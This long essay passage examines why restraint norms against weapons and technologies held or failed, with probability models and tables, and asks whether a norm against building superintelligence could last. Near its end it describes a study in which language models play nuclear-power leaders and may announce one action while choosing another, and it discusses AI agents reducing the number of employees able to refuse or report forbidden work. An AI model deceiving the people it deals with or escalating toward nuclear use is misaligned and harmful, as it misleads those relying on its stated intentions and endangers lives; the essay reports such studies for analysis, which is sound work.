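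Some cases of technological restraint are strange. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. In England, people left mechanized sawmills unused for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

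Only a few of these cases involve a norm. Maas finds that governments often stopped because a project looked unworkable or too expensive, or because officials were fighting one another. Worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases. His classifications are also open to dispute. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline engines more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how well norms work.

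Maas's most useful argument is that historians find fewer cases of restraint than there were, and attribute some of those they find to technical failure. People remember a new weapon or a broken treaty, but a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. People who do come across an abandoned project often assume that it could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

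### What the two biases do to an estimate

Let $h$ be the true share of norms that hold. Let $s$ be the chance that a norm that held gets into someone's collection of examples, and $f$ the chance that a norm that broke does. The share of successes in the collection will then be about

$$\frac{hs}{hs + (1-h)f}$$

Suppose half of all norms hold. A supporter of restraint who collects 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures will find that 82 per cent of the norms in the collection held. If Maas is right about historical memory, a historian might collect 90 per cent of the failures and only 20 per cent of the successes, and would conclude that 18 per cent held. The two biases cancel only if they are equally strong, and nobody has measured either. If a success could be anywhere from five times to a fifth as likely as a failure to enter a collection, then a collection in which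 half the norms held is compatible with a true share of 17 to 83 per cent.

Anyone collecting examples of norms also has to decide whose restraint to count. About 97 per cent of the landmine treaty's members stayed when the five withdrew, but only two of the eight members bordering Russia kept to it. Including actors who were never tempted to break a norm makes any norm look strong. The date of the survey matters too, since one done in 2024 would have found that no country had ever left the treaty.

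A fairer test would fix the list of norms before anyone knew the outcomes. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 provides a very small list, because its delegates adopted three declarations banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, explosives dropped from balloons or similar new craft. States broke the ban on gas in 1915 and later rebuilt it. Armies have mostly kept the ban on expanding bullets, although many police forces use them. Germany and France declined to renew the ban on bombing from the air in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an airplane, in Libya. Three cases are far too few to give a rate, but how well each ban held fits the failures described above. Expanding bullets offered armies little that ordinary bullets did not, gas was sometimes useful, and bombing from the air changed how states fight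 wars.

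## Why some norms held without pervasive surveillance, and how long they could last

Norms differ in many ways besides the benefit of breaking them. The table compares six norms on eight points and gives each norm's record so far.

| | Chemical attack | Nuclear attack | Cloning a child | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Biological weapons | Large-scale geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
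| Access cost | Low for chlorine, higher for nerve agents | Very high | Low for an embryo, high for a child | Perhaps a few thousand dollars, plus IVF | Low for materials, high for skill | $1–10 billion a year |
| Capable actors | Most industrial states, some armed groups | Nine states | Many clinics could try, none could count on a live birth | Many clinics | Many states could try, few have succeeded | Large states |
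| Benefit to the violator | Often small | Sometimes very large | Small for most people | Large for a few couples | Disputed for states, large for people who want mass death | Large if it works |
| Substitutes | Explosives | Conventional weapons, for most targets | IVF, donated eggs or sperm | Choosing an embryo without the mutation | Other weapons | Cutting emissions, which is slow |
| Bright line | Clear for lethal gas, blurred for tear gas | Very clear | Clear | Clear | Blurred, because defensive research looks similar | Clear at full scale, blurred for experiments |
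| Visibility of a breach | Good, but the attacker can deny it | Immediate | Poor | Poor | Poor | Very good |
| Gatekeepers | Commanders, chemical suppliers | Heads of government, officers | Clinics, funders, journals | Clinics, funders, ethics boards | Laboratories, suppliers | Governments, funders |
| Verification | Declarations and inspections | None for use, inspections for nuclear material | Licensing of clinics in some countries | Licensing, ethics review | No treaty inspections | No formal system |
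| Record | Repeated breaches by a few states | No breach since 1945 | No confirmed breach | One known violator | Secret Soviet program for almost 20 years | No breach |

The norms that lasted differed from those that broke mainly in how much a violator stood to gain and whether he could get it another way. Commanders who gave up gas still had explosives, and couples who cannot clone a child can usually have one by IVF, but submarine captains had no lawful way to cut off an enemy's supplies. The restraint on nuclear attack is harder to explain this way, since American leaders accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

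A clear rule seems to affect how a norm fails more than whether it fails. The limits on bombing cities were blurred, and they eroded raid by raid. The landmine treaty had a clearer rule, and five governments left it openly.

How easily violations can be seen or verified does not separate the norms that held from those that were broken. A cloned child would be very hard to identify, yet the norm against cloning has no confirmed breach. The norm against chemical weapons has the most thorough inspections and the longest list of breaches. This record doesn't show that inspections are useless, because governments set them up where they expect cheating, so the norms with the most inspectors tend to be the ones under the most strain.

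Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the remaining factors. Even if each of the eight factors had only two possible values, they could combine in 256 ways. Nuclear weapons are expensive, few states own them, heads of government control them, and everyone would notice their use. Any of these facts might explain why no state has used them since 1945. None of the six cases involves a technology that thousands of people can afford and operate, that greatly benefits the user, and that has no substitute. Antipersonnel mines come closest, and most of the treaty members that felt threatened by Russia gave up the norm.

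### Why some weapons bans succeed

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed a longer list of attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They argue that a ban succeeds when states want it enough (desirability) and can make it work (feasibility).

How desirable a ban is depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people think it is. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately, or threatens the political order. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, at least against Christians, in 1097 and 1139. A commoner with little training could use it to kill an armored knight, which had once taken years of practice. The ban failed completely because rulers who disliked the crossbow still wanted crossbowmen. The 1995 ban on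 lasers that permanently blind people has held much better. Armies lose little by obeying it because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

The feasibility of an agreement depends on four conditions. The rule must be clear and simple, states must be able to obey it in the middle of a war and see whether others are obeying it, and the agreement should need the consent of as few states as possible. "No gas" is a simpler rule than a list of circumstances in which a submarine may sink a ship. It also helps if a ban can build on an older one, as the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient prohibitions of poison. Scharre and Lamberth find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes almost no difference. States have violated treaties in wartime and kept unwritten understandings, such as the American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs.

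They also say that armies in the heat of war hold back because they fear reprisals rather than international disapproval. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after hearing that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught with one. Elsewhere they allow that a state's own sense of what is appropriate can also restrain it, and they need that explanation for American restraint in Korea and Vietnam. Fear of reprisal in kind cannot restrain a fertility clinic or an anonymous attacker, so this part of their account applies least to technologies that individuals can use.

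Of the 44 attempts in their summary table, the two authors count six as outright failures, three as short-lived, and three as treaties that worked for a time and then collapsed. They count most of the others as at least partly successful, but some of these successes were easy because the agreements forbade things few states wanted to do, such as putting weapons on the moon. They also drew their explanatory factors from this same history, so a good fit is not an independent test.

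Events since 2022 are a better test. Finland has left the landmine treaty and Ukraine has suspended it. Scharre and Lamberth had rated the treaty generally successful, but they also warned that these mines have clear military value and that both countries had suggested in 2014 that they might withdraw. This supports their claim that military value matters most, but makes their rating look too generous.

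### Checks that did not cover everyone

None of the six norms required watching a whole population, but several relied on narrower checks. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material in states that have promised not to build a bomb, and Britain licenses every clinic that handles human embryos. Other checks worked only after a violation, as when a Chinese court punished He Jiankui for editing embryos or when investigators traced chemical attacks in Syria.

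States have also checked one another without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to verify the missile treaties of the 1970s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of warships but had no provision for verification. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because states could observe one another's shipyards anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers work that a government can hide indoors.

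The longest-lasting restraint on the list relied on controlling a small group of craftsmen. Guns reached Japan in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. In 1607 the new government of Tokugawa Ieyasu, which had recently ended a long period of civil war, ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, Nagahama. Nobody could order a gun without the government's permission, and it approved almost no orders but its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether they made guns or not. For most of the next two centuries it bought a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years, in a country with about half a million samurai.

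Japan's restraint with guns lasted about 250 years. The historian Noel Perrin, on whom Scharre and Lamberth rely, partly credits the samurai's attachment to the sword. Another historian, David Howell, has since pointed out that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, so Japan mainly gave up using guns in war, rather than owning them. Japan also had no foreign enemy nearby for most of that time. It rearmed within a generation after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The fleet's cannons fired 64-pound shot, while the guns defending the Japanese coast were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

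These examples count against the claim that restraining a cheap technology requires watching everyone. But the Tokugawa government could not have controlled guns this way if every household had been able to make one.

### Practical skill as a rival to conscience

For some weapons, a lack of skill is the main obstacle to violating the norm. This makes it hard to attribute the small number of biological attacks to conscience, because people who cannot make a weapon will not use it, whatever they believe.

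Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, has made the strongest case that skill is the main barrier to bioweapons. She argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a program can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. She developed the argument in a 2015 book of the same name, which compares the American and Soviet programs with the smaller, secret efforts of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo.

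Much of what a biologist needs to know is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of scientists who say their cells look happy but cannot explain what they mean. When the Soviet Union founded a weapons laboratory called Vector in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with veterans of another laboratory to train them. American scientists, who had no one to learn from, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. Experience with one microbe also helped little with the next, so a program that failed with one and switched to another had to start again.

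Secrecy slows learning. A hidden program keeps its scientists apart, so a person with a problem may never learn that a colleague has solved it. It also promotes people for loyalty. South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, adds that Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited.

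Experts can overlook their own skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a weapon from anthrax, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the work stage by stage. At each stage he mentioned something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally admitted it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

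In the decision rule $B < K + pS + M$, years of failed experiments belong to the access cost $K$. A method may look cheap because its ingredients are cheap, while $K$ remains high. The rarity of attacks is then weak evidence about the internalized cost $M$. Evidence about conscience has to come from people who already have the skill, and it is mixed. Almost none of the Soviet program's staff refused publicly. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. But nearly all microbiologists have never tried to hurt anyone, though most of them have no reason to.

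Skill and conscience also affect each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer said that because biological weapons are so strongly taboo, the people who try to make them have mostly been dictators and cults, who run laboratories badly. If he is right, the taboo has raised $K$ by keeping capable scientists away and forcing everyone else to work in secret. He concluded that the failures of Iraq and Aum may be a poor guide to what a well-managed group could do.

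New tools could also weaken the skill barrier. In the roundtable, Lynn Eden notes that biologists announced CRISPR gene editing as the book was nearing completion, and she asks whether the book's claims will still hold. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such worries that a tool is useless without someone who can tell when it has gone wrong, and that each new tool brings new problems. In the interview, she also doubted that a machine could judge whether cells are healthy. She said this before current AI systems existed, so her doubts are weak evidence about what those systems can teach a beginner. If the skill barrier falls, conscience and policing will have to restrain people who were previously held back by a lack of skill.

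### How long the record suggests a norm could last

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. To turn this into a forecast, suppose that the norm has the same chance $q$ of failing every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of 81 years without a failure is then

$$(1-q)^{81}$$

The chance of such a clean record is about 5 per cent when the yearly risk, $q$, is 3.7 per cent, and smaller when $q$ is higher. The record therefore rules out a yearly risk above about 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, but it doesn't rule out 3.7 per cent itself. At that rate, the norm would have a 2 per cent chance of lasting another century.

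The 3.7 per cent figure is an upper limit. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate instead. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* explains, if all $n$ cases so far have fitted a pattern, the probability that the next case will fit it too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ under Laplace's rule. After 81 years without nuclear use, the chance of use in the next year is therefore 1 in 83, or about 1.2 per cent. If the annual risk stayed at 1.2 per cent, the norm would have a 30 per cent chance of lasting a century.

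But under Laplace's rule, the 1.2 per cent estimate would fall with each further year without an attack, because each such year would be new evidence that the risk is low. Applying the rule year by year gives a chance of 82/182, or 45 per cent, of another century without an attack. The difference between updating the estimate and keeping it fixed is much larger over 1,000 years.

| Assumption about the yearly risk | Risk next year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
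|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the 95 per cent upper limit | 3.7% | 2% | Practically zero |
| Constant, at Laplace's estimate | 1.2% | 30% | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Laplace's estimate, revised every year | 1.2% | 45% | 8% |
| Constant, at the rate that gives an even chance over 1,000 years | 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* suspects that many long-range risk estimates are too high because people may estimate a short-term risk and simply project it forward.

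The last row shows that for a norm to last 1,000 years, the risk of someone breaking it could be only 0.07 per cent a year. The nuclear record is compatible with a risk that low, but also with much higher ones. Ruling out a higher risk at 95 per cent confidence would take about 4,300 years without an attack. If ten thousand people could each break the norm independently, each could have only about one chance in 14 million of doing so in a given year.

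Laplace's rule also usually overestimates the risk of unprecedented events, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes, because it starts from even odds that the pattern will break at the first opportunity. Its answer can also depend on whether one counts in years or days, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to correct in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. This barely matters for the nuclear record, whose chance of lasting another century is about 45 per cent either way.

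The starting assumption matters far more. Laplace's rule implies that every pattern will break eventually. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that leaves some chance of a pattern never breaking. Suppose someone in 1945 had given the norm an even chance of being unbreakable, and had otherwise followed Laplace. After 81 years without a break, that person would put the chance at 82 in 83. Hardly anyone would have started from that belief, but no one could show from the record alone that it was wrong.

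A constant yearly risk of the norm breaking is probably the least realistic assumption in these calculations. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent today but doubles every 20 years because the technology keeps getting cheaper. The norm then has about a 41 per cent chance of lasting a century, compared with 90 per cent if the risk stays constant. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years as people come to take the norm for granted, the norm has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting a century, and nearly the same chance of lasting forever. Whether a norm can last very long therefore depends less on today's risk than on whether the risk is rising or falling, which is hard to tell from an unbroken record.

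These figures are also based on the assumption that the first breach ends the norm. A single nuclear attack might destroy the taboo, or it might horrify people enough to strengthen it. States have broken the norm against poison gas many times since 1915, but most armies still follow it. A norm against a technology that could kill billions of people in one accident would not get this chance to recover.

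### Whether each generation can persuade the next

Matthew Barnett claimed that a pause on AI could last more than a few decades only under a global police state. Jeffrey Heninger replies in part that the United States did not complete any nuclear power plant ordered after 1978 until 2023, while the rest of the economy carried on. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government to be the cause. Heninger adds that most invention in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a center, the work does not usually just move to a country with looser rules.

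Heninger also makes a more general argument. However much power an institution starts with, it can last 1,000 years only if it survives for one generation and then convinces the next that it is worth keeping. This applies to a police state too, since it needs officers, informants and leaders who believe in it. He therefore expects an institution with less power to outlast a police state if it is better at winning people over.

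East Germany supports Heninger's argument. In 1989 its secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. The government still fell within weeks that autumn, once large crowds protested and officials were unwilling to shoot. North Korea has lasted much longer, since 1948, but it also teaches young children to revere the ruling family. Heninger's argument would be weaker against a system like Bostrom's, in which software did most of the watching. Such a government would still have to persuade some people, but perhaps only a few thousand.

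The argument also leaves open whether norms are durable, because it shows only that police states need believers too. Heninger concedes that most of his historical evidence comes from global pauses of about 50 years. He considers this useful for judging a 100-year pause, but says there is much less evidence about 1,000 years. If a generation is 25 years, a norm must be passed on 40 times in 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it needs about a 98.3 per cent chance of surviving each handover.

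People often fail to pass on even the memory of a disaster. In 2019 Václav Fanta and colleagues examined 1,293 settlements founded along a Czech river system over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people built new settlements in safer places. The next generation built closer to the water again. Fanta and colleagues concluded that the memory depended on living witnesses. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because building near a river breaks no norm and cheap land near water is a constant temptation. But if fear of nuclear weapons also depends on living witnesses, it may soon weaken. By March 2025 fewer than 100,000 officially recognized survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were alive, and their average age was about 86.

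American disapproval of the atomic bombings has so far grown as the witnesses have died. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 70 per cent of Americans aged 65 or older called the bombings justified, but only 47 per cent of those under 30 did. Younger people, who have no memory of the war, may have learned the norm from schools, films and politics. But the survey experiments on Iran suggest that condemning a past attack is easier than refusing a future one.

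Attitudes can also last for centuries without central enforcement. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. Although this attitude was a hatred rather than a restraint, its persistence suggests that families and neighbors can pass on an attitude for some twenty generations. The link largely disappeared in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade or with many newcomers. A norm against a dangerous technology would have to survive in places like these, where people move often and learn from strangers.

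A norm that people almost never break may be especially hard to pass on. In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, punishment helped people internalize norms. But when breaches are very rare, young people seldom see anyone punished, and they may come to regard the rule as a historical curiosity. Professional training can partly make up for this among those who receive it, because a teacher can explain a prohibition to every new class of chemists or doctors even if nobody has broken it in living memory.

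## Whether AI has the features that let other norms hold

A teacher can pass on a prohibition only if students can tell what it forbids. A norm against superintelligence could forbid at least four different acts, and none makes as simple a rule as "no gas".

### What exactly the norm would forbid

| Forbidden act | Bright line | Visibility of a breach | Useful work it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
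| Training a model with more than a set amount of computation | Exact, but only a stand-in for danger | Good while training needs large data centers | Large models of every kind, safe or not |
| Building superintelligence | Clear in principle, open to dispute in any real case | Poor until the system exists | Little that AI does today |
| Letting AI improve itself without human direction | Blurred, because direction is a matter of degree | Poor outside the company | Some automated programming and research |
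| Publishing methods that make training cheaper | Blurred, because many papers do this a little | Very good for papers, poor for private sharing | Much ordinary computer science |

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposes indefinite limits on the computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast it may run. He suggests that about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 took, may mark the boundary between AI that competes with typical people and AI that surpasses them. Inspectors can count operations, but they must first agree on a method, because a chip's speed can vary tenfold with the precision of its arithmetic. Aguirre also notes that developers need considerably less computation if they start from an existing model. Governments would have to lower the limit as training methods improved, and people are unlikely to feel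 strongly about a number that keeps changing. Developers have since trained dozens of models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a limit there would now forbid products in daily use.

A rule against building superintelligence comes closer to what people might abhor. But it is hard to apply because AI can surpass humans at one ability after another. Aguirre lists fourteen human abilities, such as planning and learning, that critics considered weak or missing in the AI of early 2024. If a system surpassed people at twelve of them and lagged at two, its developer could deny having built superintelligence. A developer might also break the rule unknowingly, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

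A ban on AI self-improvement without human direction has a different problem, which is that the human direction can be a formality. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next models, and a manager who approves thousands of changes without reading them is still formally in charge. Many states have accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. But a president can reserve the decision to launch for himself, which is harder to do with the many small decisions that make up AI research.

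Publication is easy to see, but a ban on it would let a company go on using its discoveries in secret. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that software resembles speech, so regulating it could conflict with the First Amendment in the United States. Leo Szilard sought a similar restraint on publication when he urged physicists to keep research on nuclear fission secret, but a team in Paris published its results in 1939. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success, although they probably contributed to later censorship. She also cites Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project that AI developers could not keep their key ideas secret even with equally strict security.

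People could internalize one rule while inspectors check compliance with another. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors verify this by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Similarly, researchers could refuse to build superintelligence while inspectors monitored computation. This would work only while the amount of computation remained a fair guide to what a model can do.

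### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Six differences matter most for whether a norm would hold.

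**Private benefit.** A company can sell every model it builds on the way to superintelligence, whereas an unfinished nerve agent is worth nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that self-governance by companies and professions is not enough when the reward for a harmful act outweighs the disapproval it brings, and they expect this to be true of AI.

Ali Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, develops this into a general theory of why groups fail to cooperate. He gives five conditions that together produce such a failure:

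1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between two options, one of which harms the others.
3. The harmful option pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if everyone held back than if nobody did.
5. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and that it compares badly with successful arms control in eight respects, including verification, substitutes and the cost of entry. His evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. This is a weak test, because no established norm forbade drones and the two countries were already fighting.

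His third condition also assumes much of what is in dispute. In Cristina Bicchieri's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who feels guilty enough about cheating no longer does better by cheating. An internalized norm can therefore keep the condition from holding, and Dasdan's conclusion follows only if developers' internalized cost $M$ is small. Aguirre also responds to the problem of private benefit, arguing that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below his limit. If so, the norm has to outweigh only the extra profit from exceeding the limit. That profit could still be enormous if the first company to exceed it won the whole market.

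**Gradual progress.** People find it easier to refuse an act that differs in kind from what they did before. The limits on bombing cities eroded raid by raid, and AI also improves in small steps. States have nevertheless kept to arbitrary numbers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Nothing special happens at 150 kilotons, but both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, although the treaty did not take effect until 1990. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, and scientists disagreed about whether the measurements were accurate enough to tell. Both countries could also keep testing smaller bombs, so the limit restricted them little.

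**Easy copying.** Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs of AI into algorithms, data and computing power, and point out that people can easily copy, share or steal the first two. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen, writing about AI weapons for the Hoover Institution, observes that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. States may also have more to lose from inspection, because counting bombs doesn't weaken them, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an enemy knows about it.

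Still, nobody can copy the chips a model needs, or the model itself before someone has trained it. A norm would therefore have to prevent the training, as Peter Barnett concluded for a treaty. That would make it stricter than the nuclear taboo, which allows states to build and keep nuclear weapons.

**Prestige.** Poison gas had few admirers after 1918, but researchers who build the most capable AI win fame and high salaries. Governments want prestige too, and Hatz cites work on the Space Race suggesting that this may also drive the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. But a field can lose its prestige. Eugenics was respectable science in much of Europe and North America until the 1930s and lost its standing after the Nazis' crimes, although Sweden and several American states went on sterilizing people for decades. Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had once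 hoped to create it. They changed their minds without a disaster, though they had no product to give up.

People have not agreed on any AI disaster comparable to the gas attacks at Ypres or the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed everyone what those weapons did. Experts still dispute how dangerous AI is. States have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it in war, with mixed results. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held well, but the 1899 ban on gas shells failed in the next major war.

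A disaster also doesn't guarantee action. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed an American proposal, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews, saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another study describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which such radical proposals got a hearing. An AI disaster might create another such period, provided people survived it and agreed on its cause.

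**Harm from a single breach.** The norm against poison gas has survived many violations, but a single violation might end a norm against building superintelligence. Suppose ten organizations could build it and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating the norm each year. The chance that all ten would comply for a century is about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that the norm lasts 30 years, each organization's annual chance of violating it would have to be about one in 2,800.

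Those figures matter less if a breach does not cause the harm immediately. Training a large model takes weeks or months, during which other states might find out and intervene. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on vital AI infrastructure would deter states from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Such threats restrain states through fear rather than conviction, and they work only if rivals notice the project in time. People also disagree about whether one superintelligent system would be catastrophic. If it were not, people could learn from the first breach and strengthen the norm, as they did with gas.

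### Whether great powers give up what they cannot replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, which counts strongly against a ban on development. Trabucco similarly writes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

The best-known cases fit this claim. Armies that gave up gas kept their explosives, and when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. The closest thing to a counterexample may be the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against ballistic missiles, since nothing else could shoot down an incoming warhead. But neither country knew how to build a defense that would stop a large attack, so they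 gave up little.

The claim is less decisive than it sounds, because few technologies have been both so powerful and so hard to replace. It is also hard to refute, because when a state gives up a weapon, a historian can nearly always find something else that served part of the same purpose.

Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what people want it for. A hospital or a software company could probably do very well with weaker AI. A government could not if it feared that a rival would build superintelligence and be able to control it. But Aguirre thinks it likely that nobody could control superintelligence. If both governments believed that, they would have no use for it as a weapon and would not need a substitute. The precedents would then be a poor guide, since they concern weapons that states expected to work for them.

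Emery-Xu and colleagues see only one multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent, in which a few powers keep the technology, stop others from getting it and accept norms about its use. This arrangement would not help if building the system were itself dangerous. They also discuss an international monopoly, in which a single organization controls the most advanced AI. It would require less intrusive monitoring, but states might lose some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

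### Features that favor restraint

AI also has some features that could make restraint easier than it was with earlier weapons. Unlike the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who returned safely, the builders of a superintelligence might die with everyone else if they lost control of it.

The fear of harming oneself can change the incentives. Suppose two companies can each build a superintelligence. A company gains 10 if it alone builds one, and 5 if both do. If at least one company builds one, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100, so each company's expected loss from disaster is 20.

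| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company refrains** | 0 | −20 |
| **Company builds** | −10 | −15 |

The company does better by refraining if its rival refrains, but if the rival builds, the company faces the disaster anyway and may as well take its share of the profit. So it should refrain if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to refrain. Dasdan's third condition no longer holds, and a shared norm could succeed just by making each company confident that the other will refrain.

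But the result depends on how likely the companies think a disaster is. If they put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 20, each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. The threshold is 10 per cent, where the expected loss equals the profit from building alone. This fear doesn't restrain a developer that believes its system is safe, and with several developers, the most optimistic one decides the outcome.

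The small number of companies able to build advanced AI also helps a norm hold. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the AI supply chain has several chokepoints and that production may tend to concentrate in a few large firms. Inspectors can watch a handful of companies, and the companies can watch one another. How long the number stays small depends on how quickly the cost of training falls.

A norm could also slow the work by driving away the people and money it needs. Investors would hesitate to pay for the largest data centers if they expected the product to become illegal or disgraceful. Talented researchers might prefer other fields, and those who stayed would have fewer colleagues to learn from. But the most scrupulous people might leave first, and a government might then provide the money in secret.

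### Who would still be able to refuse

Past restraint relied on many people besides the top leader. General Marshall could not have gassed Japanese soldiers on his own, and State Department planners resisted even discussing small nuclear weapons. AI companies have met similar resistance. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyze drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

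AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, could reduce the number of people in a position to object. Suppose each employee on a forbidden project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With a thousand employees, at least one almost certainly will. If agents take over most of the work and only 20 employees remain, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The near-certainty with a thousand employees may not hold in a repressive state, where people don't decide independently whether to speak out. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, stayed secret for a long time. Even so, it would be easier to choose 20 loyal people than a thousand.

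The agents themselves might refuse to do forbidden research. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and they could train them to decline this too. But copies of a model tend to behave more alike than people do, so a thousand agents would not provide a thousand independent chances of refusal. The company that trained the model could also change the model's behavior more easily than it could change its employees' behavior. A norm built into AI agents would therefore still depend on the few people who control the training.

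AI might weaken restraint even where people keep the final decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could weaken restraint by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up a crisis and flooding decision-makers with information.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested whether AI models behave as if they shared the nuclear taboo. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

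In every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

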